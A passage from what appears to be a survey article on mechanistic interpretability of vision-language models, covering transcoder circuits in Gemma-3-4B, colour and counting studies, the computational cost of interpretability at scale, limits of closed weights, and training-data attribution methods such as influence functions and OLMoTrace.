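It is less clear why the sixth finger had no effect. Yang and colleagues' main explanation is that hand features outcompeted the features for six. But in their appendix, they report finding no feature for six in the graph, and they suspect that the vision encoder may not have passed on the information. These two problems would need different remedies, and the graph cannot show which one occurred because it includes only features that were active and influential for this prompt. Patching between pictures of five- and six-fingered hands would test more directly whether the extra finger reaches the language model.

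### Weak points of the method

The researchers ran all the interventions in the replacement model and judged the results by reading the outputs. They do not report how often a swap like the one from Mars to Earth succeeds. Small errors in 34 transcoders can also add up, so a circuit may describe the replacement model better than it describes Gemma. The study covers one model, and other people might have grouped the features differently.

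Visual features are particularly hard to interpret. Their labels depend partly on attention maps, so they share the problems of heatmaps, and these maps sometimes failed to mark any relevant region. The graphs also contained many near-identical visual features, perhaps because each transcoder covers only one layer and has to learn the same feature again. In an image of the sum 1 + 2, Yang and colleagues found features for "3" in the middle layers, but it was hard to distinguish features that did the addition from those that only represented its result.

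*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) describes new transcoders trained for the same Gemma model. On average, these left about 5% of the variance in each layer's output unexplained. In the paper's examples, removing the image patches that the transcoders marked as important lowered the probability of the word in question more than removing those marked by sparse autoencoders. When the researchers paired a photograph with a question that did not need it, such as "What is 20 + 30?", removing the marked patches had almost no effect. This is a useful control because a method that always found visual evidence could not show when the model relied on the image.

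A classifier that used only the shape of the graph, including measures such as how far apart its linked tokens were, scored an AUC of 0.68 at recognising false answers in a set of 150, compared with 0.55 for guessing. So the graphs contain some information about errors, but far too little to rely on. Of the 40,960 features, only 4 were active for just one word, and 45 were active for every word. Requiring a feature to respond to just one word is a harsh test of readability, since a good "red" feature should also respond to "scarlet", but features that are active for every word explain very little.

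Yang and colleagues' graphs begin after the vision encoder. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced circuits inside encoders, including CLIP's, in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They used icons for abstract ideas and found that colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, followed by objects and then the idea itself, as when fire and a face lead to "angry". However, their labelling procedure makes such sequences easier to find, because it gives a feature only labels that a language model has already listed as present in the icon. A feature active on the fire icon can therefore never receive a label that doesn't fit the picture. They also built a separate circuit for each image.

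### Information encoded but not used

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a VLM that calls a blue banana yellow has failed to see the blue. The study used ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters and 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, each paired with a normal version. Depending on the model, the visible colour scored higher than the object's usual colour in the last layer for 58 to 96% of the pictures.

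The activations for the blue and yellow bananas were about as far apart when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered correctly. The average distance in successful cases was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance in failures. If poor vision had caused the errors, the activations should have been more alike in the failures. Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from activations a tenth of the way through the language model, with an AUC above 0.86 in every model, and they were about equally confident whether or not the model later answered correctly. The colour had evidently reached the language model in most of the failures.

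The evidence about what happened next is weaker. Across seven models, the final gap between the scores for the two colours correlated strongly with success (0.847), while the strength of the encoding did not (0.198). But the final scores determine the answer, so the first correlation follows almost by definition.

The patching experiment has a similar problem. The researchers copied activations from the run on the yellow banana into the run on the blue one. When they replaced the activations at every position in one layer, 60 to 84% of answers changed to the usual colour, which they present as proof that the layer matters. But later layers compute the next word only from the residual stream they receive. If the whole stream comes from the yellow banana run, the model must begin its answer as it did in that run, whichever layer the researchers choose.

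Replacing only the image tokens produced nearly the whole effect in most models, while replacing the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers and replacing the last token changed at most 1%. At that depth, then, the colour was still in the image tokens. The experiment did not show why models sometimes answered with the usual colour instead.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used the same kind of pictures and came closer to a mechanism. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered the first question well, but their accuracy on the second fell from over 90% with a normal picture to between 18 and 56% with a recoloured one. In most of their errors, they gave the colour shown in the picture.

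By patching between the two questions, the researchers identified 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads as important to the choice, mostly in the second half of the network. When they set the output of the heads that promoted the choice to zero, 68 to 96% of correct answers about the usual colour changed to the visible one, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour changed. The models apparently give the visible colour unless these heads change the answer. The analysis covered only pictures for which a model had answered both questions as expected, so it does not establish that the same heads cause the error when a model calls a blue banana yellow.

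An answer read from a model's middle layers can also mislead the investigator. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied errors on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68 to 91% of the errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in some middle layer. This happened in at least 95% of the errors where the correct answer was "yes", but in fewer than 5% of those where it was "no". A middle layer that favoured "yes" for every picture would give the same result, so the correct answers found there may not be knowledge the model failed to use.

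Zhang then patched in activations from questions that the model had answered correctly, and almost nothing changed. This was meant to show that the encoded answer has no effect on the output, but it is weak evidence because the design required the two questions to have opposite correct answers. With only two options, when the model wrongly answered "no" to one question, the copied activation came from a run that had correctly ended in "no", so it was unlikely to change the output to "yes".

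Internal evidence can also cast doubt on whether a model that scores higher has learned to see better. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained a small VLM to play visual games by rewarding success. The model also became better at answering questions about the games' images, by up to about 11 percentage points. Probes on the vision encoder did no better after training than before, but in one game, a probe in the middle of the language model improved from 48 to 64%. Adding a fixed amount of attention to the image tokens in the original model reproduced part of the gain, so better use of the available information probably explains some of it.

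### How a model counts dots

A scattering of black dots has no usual number, unlike the fingers on a hand, so a model cannot answer from association alone. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots in otherwise matching layouts. They copied activations from the run on one picture into the run on the other in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model, and recorded how often the answer changed to the number of dots in the first picture.

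Before layer 15, copying the image tokens changed the answer, but copying the text tokens did not. From layer 15, the image tokens' influence fell sharply, while the influence of the prompt's last token rose to a peak at layer 23. The correct number first appeared among the logit lens's top ten words between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first in the last two layers. The model thus moves information about quantity from the image to the position where it will write the answer, and the number becomes readable there later. This probably also explains why patching the last token had no effect in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments but did in those of Lietzow and colleagues, who found their effects in later layers.

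Patching individual heads identified 43 of 784 as important for counting. Che and colleagues interpreted these heads by translating each one's output into words. One head in layer 19 attended to the dots, and its top word was the Chinese for "three". A head in layer 26 produced similar number words but paid little attention to the image, so it probably collected information that earlier heads had moved. More than a third of the most important heads for counting also mattered for reasoning tasks such as visual mathematics.

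The researchers used these findings to train the model on 8,000 simple pictures, with extra guidance for the heads they had identified. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points on two other counting tests and 1.5 points on three general tests. Identifying the circuit helped, but ordinary training on the same pictures accounted for more than half of the first gain and about two-thirds of the second, so most of the improvement is not evidence for the circuit.

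### The same task in pictures and in words

VLMs are often better at counting the words in a list than the same objects in a picture. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared how three VLMs, including a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, handled five tasks in both forms. They estimated the importance of every head and neuron from gradients on one set of prompts, then tested the resulting circuits on another set. To do this, they let the circuit run normally and gave all other components their activations from a different prompt:

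faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

LD_full is the whole model's preference for the correct answer, and LD_none is the preference that remains when every component has the wrong activations. The selected circuit was the smallest one that scored above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of components for text and 15% for images.

The circuits for the list and picture versions of the same task shared only about 18% of their components. Overlap was almost zero where the models processed the list or the picture, 12% where they processed the question, and 38% where they produced the answer. The model therefore uses mostly different parts to count items in a list and in a picture, although a person who saw only the answers might assume it has one procedure for both.

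Different components can still perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues swapped sections between the text and image circuits. Both circuits still worked with their question and answer sections swapped. But when the researchers swapped the sections that process the list and the picture, performance fell to the level of random components. The important difference therefore lies in how the models process the picture.

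They also found that image tokens came to resemble the matching words only in late layers, after much of the information had already moved to other tokens. So they inserted image tokens from later layers into earlier ones. After they searched for the best layers, accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with text. One model gained 17.8 points when judging the mood of a scene, but another gained only 0.3 when recalling facts about pictured people and landmarks. Doing the same to text usually helped less, which suggests that extra processing alone does not explain the gains.

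### When a circuit explains an answer

A circuit drawn from one prompt can fit that prompt very well and still be wrong about the next. People group and name the features after seeing the answer, and with up to 2,000 features they can come up with many plausible explanations. The circuit explains more if it predicts what an intervention will do on inputs that weren't used to find it.

Lietzow and colleagues tried this with 17 to 33 new pictures per model, such as a cube-shaped watermelon and a snowplough clearing sand. When they repeated the search from the beginning, they found 66 of the 74 heads that had promoted the choice between visible and usual colours. Switching off the heads found on the new pictures changed 38 to 59% of answers based on general knowledge and 4 to 14% of those based on the image. The difference was statistically clear in four of the five models. This is strong evidence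 that the heads do more than handle colours, though switching off exactly the original heads, without searching again, would have been a stricter test.

Even a circuit that generalises across pictures may depend on the task or the wording of the prompt. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found two routes for visual information in three VLMs, and the dominant route varied with the task and the data. Song and colleagues showed that when the prompt comes before the image, an instruction to focus on shape or colour strengthens the information about that attribute in the image tokens. A circuit for "What colour is the bus?" may therefore fail for "Describe the bus", even with the same photograph.

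A bus circuit in which "red paint" supplies most of the score for "red" can be tested on fifty new photographs. Suppressing the paint features should change the answer for red buses in unfamiliar towns, while suppressing the street features should make little difference. The street features should matter more in pictures of London too dark to show colour. If these predictions fail, the circuit may still describe how the model processed the first photograph, but it would be a poor guide to how the model names colours in general.

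## What grows harder as models get larger

Testing a circuit on fifty new photographs is practical with Gemma-3-4B because the model is small and anyone can download it. The most capable models are usually much larger, and their developers usually keep the weights private. The difficulties people often attribute to "scale" come from at least four changes: a larger model has more parameters to account for and probably more features to name, each explanation takes more computation, and outsiders often have less access. These changes needn't occur together, since a developer can publish the weights of a very large model.

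### The cost of a dictionary for Gemma-3-4B

The transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained for Gemma-3-4B are much larger than the model itself. Each covers one of the 34 layers and has 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream:

64 × 2,560 = 163,840 features

A feature has one vector of 2,560 weights for reading its input and another for writing its output. Leaving out the offsets, which are few, the transcoders together contain

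34 × 163,840 × 2 × 2,560 ≈ 28.5 billion weights

or between six and seven times as many as Gemma's 4.3 billion.

The paper's formula for the number of features is ambiguous because it includes another factor of 34, which almost certainly just adds up the features across layers. The paper's formula for the learning rate gives the size of a transcoder as 64 × 2,560. If every transcoder had 34 times as many features, the full set would contain about 970 billion weights and take up 1.9 terabytes at two bytes each, while the eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs) used for the training typically have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

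Yang and colleagues report these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | About 60 hours on 8 H100 GPUs (480 GPU-hours) |
| Computing one attribution graph for a simple question about an image | 20 minutes on one GPU |
| Finding what activates the roughly 1,000 features in a graph | 20 GPU-hours |
| Making attention maps for 28,000 images | About 2 hours on one GPU, and 2 terabytes of storage |

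Collecting the examples needed to interpret a graph takes about sixty times as much computation as producing the graph, and people still have to look at the examples. To save time, the researchers examined only features that appeared in a graph. Examining all 5.6 million features at the same rate would take about 111,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 13 years on one GPU. The true figure is probably lower, because one pass through the images can record the activations of many features at once.

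The researchers chose the number of features, 5.6 million, and Gemma may represent more or fewer properties than that. Yang and colleagues also tried 32 and 128 features per dimension, which substantially changed the share of "dead" features, which are hardly ever active. Dead features were much more common in an early layer than in the middle of the network. The size of a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a model has, and it is unclear whether a model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many features.

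### The same tools on larger models

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features for every model size. The largest model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but no more features are available to describe any one of its layers. If larger models represent more properties, these dictionaries will miss a greater share of them.

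Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models. Each of their features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Yang and colleagues suggest this design to reduce the many near-identical visual features in their graphs, since one feature could serve several layers. But the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, which gives 34 × 35 / 2 = 595 combinations of a layer to read from and a layer to write to. With 163,840 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 264 billion weights, roughly 61 times as many as the model. McDougall and colleagues found a way to make the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still had to split the weights across many devices.

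Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2, according to its 2025 announcement, which does not give the total computation used. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) reported using about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B required, and saving about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

These totals don't show how the resources needed grow with model size. The newer ones combine five model sizes, base and chat versions of each, several kinds of tool and many settings, with no separate figure for the 27-billion-parameter model. They also cover only text. Yang and colleagues compared transcoders trained on text alone with transcoders trained on text and images, and found that those trained on both left less variance unexplained in every layer, especially in the middle of the network. Each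 set was tested on its own kind of data, so the comparison is not strict. Still, explaining how a larger Gemma processes photographs may require training new tools.

The tools may also work less well on larger models, but the evidence is thin. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that replacing parts of a 2-billion-parameter model with transcoders increased its prediction errors more than replacing them with comparable sparse autoencoders did. The paper lists poor scaling to larger models as one possible reason, along with the design of newer feed-forward networks, training details and mistakes in the code. Because the experiment used only one model, it cannot show which of these explanations is right.

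### Explanations from outside

Heatmaps don't need a dictionary, but computing them can still take a lot of memory or time. Chen and colleagues measured memory use and running time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B for EAGLE, their method of searching for important image regions, and for IGOS++, which uses gradients to find a mask.

| Task | Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | EAGLE | 17.7 GB | 436 s |
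| Caption | IGOS++ | 96.9 GB | 63 s |
| Question | EAGLE | 17.4 GB | 221 s |
| Question | IGOS++ | 32.8 GB | 31 s |

A gradient method usually has to keep the activations from a run in memory to work backwards through them. EAGLE only runs the model forwards, so it needs less memory but takes about seven times as long. The difference in memory depends heavily on the settings. On another 7-billion-parameter model, Gu and colleagues reduced the memory for IGOS++ from 93.9 to 18.9 GB by using smaller images and recalculating some activations instead of storing them.

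EAGLE is slow because it has to run the model so many times. To rank n regions, it tries every remaining region at each step, so it tests n(n + 1)/2 sets of regions, or 2,080 sets for 64 regions. Each set needs one run with only the chosen regions visible and another with them removed, for a total of 4,160 runs. Gu and colleagues counted 4,092 to 4,255 runs for searches of this kind, and about 165 for their own method when it looked for one small mask instead of a full ranking. Giving each of Gemma's 256 image tokens its own region would raise EAGLE's total to about 66,000 runs.

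The number of runs depends on how finely the investigator divides the image, not on the model's size. In Chen and colleagues' results, size also had surprisingly little effect on total time, although each run should require more computation on a larger model. Going from the 3-billion to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL doubled EAGLE's memory use, but the time to explain a caption rose only from 418 to 436 seconds, and the time to explain an answer to a question fell slightly. With a 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, explaining a caption took 804 seconds. Differences in caption length or in how the models process images may have mattered more than the number of parameters.

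The number of parameters can also overstate how much computation a run takes. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 3 billion for each token. The computation needed to test how it responds when parts of a photograph are covered depends mainly on the parameters in use, while a complete account of the model would have to include them all.

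### What remains when the weights are closed

An outsider without the weights cannot calculate gradients, read attention maps, train a sparse autoencoder or trace a circuit. Their remaining options depend on what the developer's interface returns.

| Available output | Methods that still work |
|---|---|
| Text | Repainting or covering objects, planting cues, comparing answers, reading any reasoning shown |
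| Probabilities for a short answer | Occlusion maps, LIME, Shapley values, AnswerMap |
| Probabilities for any text the user supplies | EAGLE, and other maps for whole sentences |

EAGLE needs the last kind of access because it measures how likely the words of the original answer are after the image is changed. The model may respond to the changed image with a different sentence, and an interface that reports probabilities only for the words the model has just chosen would then not provide them for the original words.

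With text alone, an investigator can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, provided that the model's answers vary at random. If the true probability is p and the investigator collects N answers, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Suppose covering one region of a photograph lowers the probability of "red" from 0.55 to 0.45. Making that difference twice its standard error takes about 200 answers for each version of the photograph. An 8 by 8 occlusion map uses 65 versions, the original and 64 with one region covered, so it would need 65 × 200 = 13,000 queries. It would need only 65 if the interface returned the probability directly. Planted-cue tests and questions about repainted objects need far fewer versions of the image, so they are more practical when the interface returns only text.

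*AnswerMap* includes maps from a closed model, GPT-6-sol. For a question about one of two trucks in a photograph, a map made with 16 queries marked both trucks. Combining several grids, with 58 queries in total, narrowed the map to the correct truck. But the evidence that the method is faithful comes from open models.

Closed weights limit who can explain a model. The developer's staff can use every method in this field, and the developer can also give selected outsiders access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host independent evaluators with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures of progress, but would not necessarily explain individual answers.

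Developers of closed models often withhold the number of parameters too, so outsiders cannot easily check whether explanations get worse as these models grow. Estimates of training computation are a poor substitute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even an exact figure would not reveal a model's size. By a common rule of thumb,

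operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so 10²⁶ operations could train a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens or 200 billion parameters on 83 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters in use, so the total could be larger still.

### Are larger models less readable?

A larger model with more parts takes longer to describe, even if each part is as easy to understand as before. The claim that size itself makes models less understandable is stronger, because it implies that the parts also become harder to understand.

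*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested whether size affects interpretability, using human participants, nine image networks and the two most widely used interpretability methods of the time. Neither network size nor training set size had a detectable effect. The newest networks appeared less interpretable than older designs, and the paper suggests that interpretability had been sacrificed for accuracy. These results count against both the hope that larger models learn tidier concepts and the fear that size makes them unreadable. They suggest that design and training are more likely causes of the decline. But nine networks are too few to rule out a modest effect of size, and the experiment measured only one form of interpretability.

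Newer evidence from VLMs is indirect. *AnswerMap* tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL:

| | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (AUC) | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.813 |
| Answers changed by covering AnswerMap's region | 53.4% | 51.1% | 45.8% |
| Answers changed by covering occlusion's region | 48.8% | 50.3% | 45.0% |

Agreement hardly changed. Deletion had somewhat less effect on the largest model, but that may be because it better infers the answer from the rest of the image. The largest model is also the mixture-of-experts model, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

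Results from inside VLMs do not show a clear decline either. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could read colour in all ten of their models, including one with 72 billion parameters. LatentLens gave low scores to two models with more than 30 billion parameters, but Krojer and colleagues' later correction suggests that such scores may reflect the measuring tool rather than the model.

Written reasoning is the clearest example of an explanation that may become less useful as models improve, because recent models can solve harder problems without writing out steps. Both depth and better training contribute to this ability, so parameter count alone would not predict it.

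Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models grow. This could happen even if features stay just as readable, because larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, and researchers cannot study an ability in a model that does not have it. Google DeepMind gives such abilities as a reason for building interpretability tools for its 27-billion-parameter model. Its example is a biology model of that size that helped researchers find a possible new route to treating cancer.

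### Complete accounts and useful parts

Researchers disagree about whether to try to understand a model completely. Barez and colleagues contrast "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, with "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for tools that work on particular safety tasks.

The numbers for Gemma-3-4B show what a complete account would involve. With 163,840 features in each of 34 layers, there are

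163,840² × (34 × 33 / 2) ≈ 15 trillion

possible links between features in different layers. Most are probably negligible, but researchers would have to establish that. Doubling the features in each layer would quadruple the number of possible links. Attribution graphs are manageable because each covers a single photograph and question.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a more pragmatic approach, in which the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, though it hopes others will find the collection useful. The team recommends dictionaries of 262,000 features in most cases for finding individual features. For circuits, it says 16,000 may be the better choice, because larger dictionaries give a richer analysis but can require a great deal of computation on larger models.

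How much understanding is enough depends on the question. Suppose a hospital wants to know why a VLM misreads images from one of its scanners. A single feature that represents an artefact of that scanner could be enough to explain the errors, if suppressing it corrects them on new images. If the hospital instead wants assurance that the model never uses a patient's race, finding a single feature is not enough, because the model could also encode race elsewhere. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of mechanistic interpretability.

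For now, the evidence favours modest goals, since Yang and colleagues' circuits leave out the vision encoder even for a model as small as Gemma-3-4B. One advantage of partial tools is that researchers can test whether they work. Those tests should also include simpler methods, which did better in the steering comparison Lamsiyah and colleagues describe.

### Labels written by other models

People still do much of the work of interpreting features. Yang and colleagues relied on human experts to draw their circuits because they considered this the most accurate method, and they judged existing feature-labelling software too expensive to run. They also say the human effort made their circuits hard to evaluate quantitatively. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 464,000 hours, or some 230 years of full-time work, to go through Gemma's 5.6 million transcoder features.

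Language models can label many features in parallel, so the work is limited by available computation rather than labour. Investigators could then find features they had not thought to look for. They could also relabel a dictionary of features after each change to the model being studied, which would be impractical by hand.

Faster labelling doesn't make the labels more accurate. An automatic procedure of this kind produced the poor label scores in Chiaburu and colleagues' image experiments. High scores are not strong evidence either, since Korznikov and colleagues' near-random features also scored well. The labelling model can also make the same mistakes as the model whose features it labels. If it associates London streets with red buses, it might label a feature "red bus" when the feature responds to the street.

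*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* proposes using its dataset of human responses to develop automatic measures of interpretability, which developers could eventually use as a training objective. This would address readability directly instead of waiting for it to improve with scale. But a network might learn to score well on such a measure without becoming easier to understand, much as a concept bottleneck can score well while its concepts mean something other than what their labels suggest. To detect this, developers would need new human judgements that were not used in training.

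Software can also test a feature's label by changing the feature's activation and observing how the model's output changes, but testing every one of Gemma's transcoder features this way on fifty photographs would take about 280 million runs of the model.

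## What undisclosed training data hide

Even completing all those runs would show only what each feature does in the trained model, not why training produced it. Suppose that, in the circuit for the bus photograph, "London street" features raise the score for "red". The model may have learned this link from photographs, from captions, or from travel guides without pictures. It may also have trained on this exact photograph, with a caption that mentions a red bus. The circuit could look much the same in each case. A heatmap could too, because covering the bus can stop the model from recognising the colour, the kind of vehicle or the particular photograph.

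A model can answer correctly by using the image, a learned association or a memorised example. An investigator can find out whether it used the image by changing the image so that the usual answer becomes wrong. They usually need the training data to tell a general association from a memorised example.

### Expectations that override the image

Gemma's answer of "5" for a six-fingered hand was one case of an expectation overriding an image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, for such errors. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a chicken a third leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones,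 accuracy averaged 17.05% over seven tasks, and about 76% of all answers were the wrong ones the researchers had predicted.

That average combines different tasks. One used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored 51% and guessing would give 50%. Another used grids invented for the study, so the misleading expectation came from the rest of the picture and not from training. On the other five tasks, which relied on knowledge of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards, accuracy averaged 9%, and it was 2% for animal legs.

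Poor vision does not seem to be the main cause. Simple classifiers using only vision encoder activations reached 95% accuracy on the leg-counting task. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, though a plain background may also make things easier to count. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Vo and colleagues take this to confirm that the bias comes from text, but captions also pair the word "Adidas" with pictures of three stripes, so the experiment cannot show which kind of data was responsible. The study covers models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

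The same kind of error could matter on a building site. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, pasted the same worker into 355 construction scenes twice, once near an excavator and once far from it. Two VLMs were then asked whether the worker was in danger of being struck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B labeled all of them so. In the quarter of scenes where the worker was farthest away, Qwen's rate was still 66%.

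Both models registered the worker's distance from the machine to some extent. A classifier could predict it from their activations, with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, and about three-quarters of the near scenes got a higher hazard score than their far versions. But the worker's presence affected the score more. In Qwen, adding a distant worker to an empty scene raised the hazard score by 1.48, and moving the worker close to the machine added another 0.62. In InternVL, the increases were 3.26 and 1.03.

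Zhou attributes the false alarms to a learned association between danger and the presence of both workers and excavators. The comparison of presence with distance only weakly supports this. The question was about "the visible worker", so it applies only when a worker is present, and even a careful person might then raise their estimate of the danger. InternVL also called every scene hazardous after the worker had been removed, and Qwen did so for every image when the words describing the task were blanked out. Perhaps training taught both models to favor a warning whenever someone asks about safety. Zhou did not examine their training data, so the study does not show which explanation is correct. Zhou also searched for attention heads or neurons whose removal would stop the false alarms without hiding real hazards, and found none. Finding one would have shown where the tendency is in the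 model, but not how it arose.

### Counting concepts in the training data

With an open dataset, researchers can count how often a model encountered something. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for 4,029 concepts in five collections of images and text. They counted an example only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP's accuracy, the relationship was roughly

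accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

If a model recognised 40% of pictures of a concept after training on 1,000 examples and 50% after training on 10,000, it would need about 100,000 examples to reach 60%.

Models might also do better on common concepts because their training sets contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million training images. In a model trained on the rest, a concept's frequency still predicted performance. Outside researchers could not run this check on a model whose training images were secret.

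Later research looked at combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in its training data, and performance depended on how common each object was individually. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, instead measured how strongly two words go together in captions:

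PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If "bus" appears in 1% of captions and "street" in 2%, both would appear in 0.02% by chance. If they appear together in 0.1%, that is five times as often as expected, and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Because PMI divides by the individual frequencies, a pair doesn't score low just because its words are rare.

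Qu and Xie tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset, on 200,000 pictures they generated of paired objects. Its accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the highest. Generated pictures may be worse for unusual pairs, so Qu and Xie also pasted small images of other objects into ordinary photographs, and found a gap of 10 points. LLaVA-1.5, built on a CLIP encoder trained on the same dataset, had a 15-point gap when it answered questions about text in photographs. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", it also answered "yes" more often when the words in the question commonly occurred together.

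OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Qu and Xie had to train their own LLaVA to make this comparison. They then tested the standard version, which uses OpenAI's encoder, using word counts from LAION-400M in place of counts from CLIP's data. The pattern was almost the same, with gaps of 10 and 13 points on two tests. Public data can therefore help predict which kinds of question a closed model will answer less accurately, probably because different collections of web data have similar contents. Public data cannot show whether the closed model was trained on a particular photograph.

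### Estimating the influence of one example

Measuring a training example's effect on an output by removing it and retraining the model is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. Let L(z) be the model's loss, or error, on a training example z, and L(t) its loss on the case to be explained, such as the answer "red" for the bus. Then

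I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇²L(zᵢ)

change in L(t) if z is removed ≈ −I(z, t) / n

The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) describe how a small change to each parameter would affect the two losses. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss over all n training examples curves, and so how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

Suppose the model has only one parameter, and raising it lowers both losses, with gradients of −3 for the training example and −2 for the bus. If H is 4, the influence is −(−2) × ¼ × (−3) = −1.5. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one would raise the loss on the bus by about 0.0015, so the example made "red" slightly more likely. If H were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large. Some researchers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*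 (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining the model. The method also found connections that a search for similar pictures would miss. For example, one training image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two images as very different.

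The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for large networks, and Barez and colleagues report that the original formula works poorly on them. H is also enormous. For Gemma-3-4B, it would have 4.3 billion rows and 4.3 billion columns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, the entries would need over 300 times as much storage as the data Google DeepMind stored to produce Gemma Scope 2.

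Researchers therefore change the question slightly and ask how the parameters would move if one example counted for more while the model stayed close to its present predictions and parameters. This replaces H with a matrix that always has an inverse, even if training stopped early. EK-FAC approximates that matrix one layer at a time, using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and a correction to their scale. For a weight matrix that expands Gemma's 2,560 numbers to 10,240, the two smaller matrices have about 111 million entries, while the full matrix would have 687 trillion.

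Another approach, called datamodels, is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were included. TRAK needs less computation because it treats a trained model as approximately linear, compresses its gradients and averages the results over a few models. All these methods require the training examples. An outsider with Gemma's weights could calculate the gradient for the bus photograph, but would have no training gradients to compare it with.

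### Searching for exact matches

If the training text is available, searching it can take much less computation than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the language model OLMo 2. The tool sorts every position in the text in advance by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. To find the longest match for a phrase, it looks up where the phrase would belong in that order and checks the neighbouring entries. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes less than five seconds.

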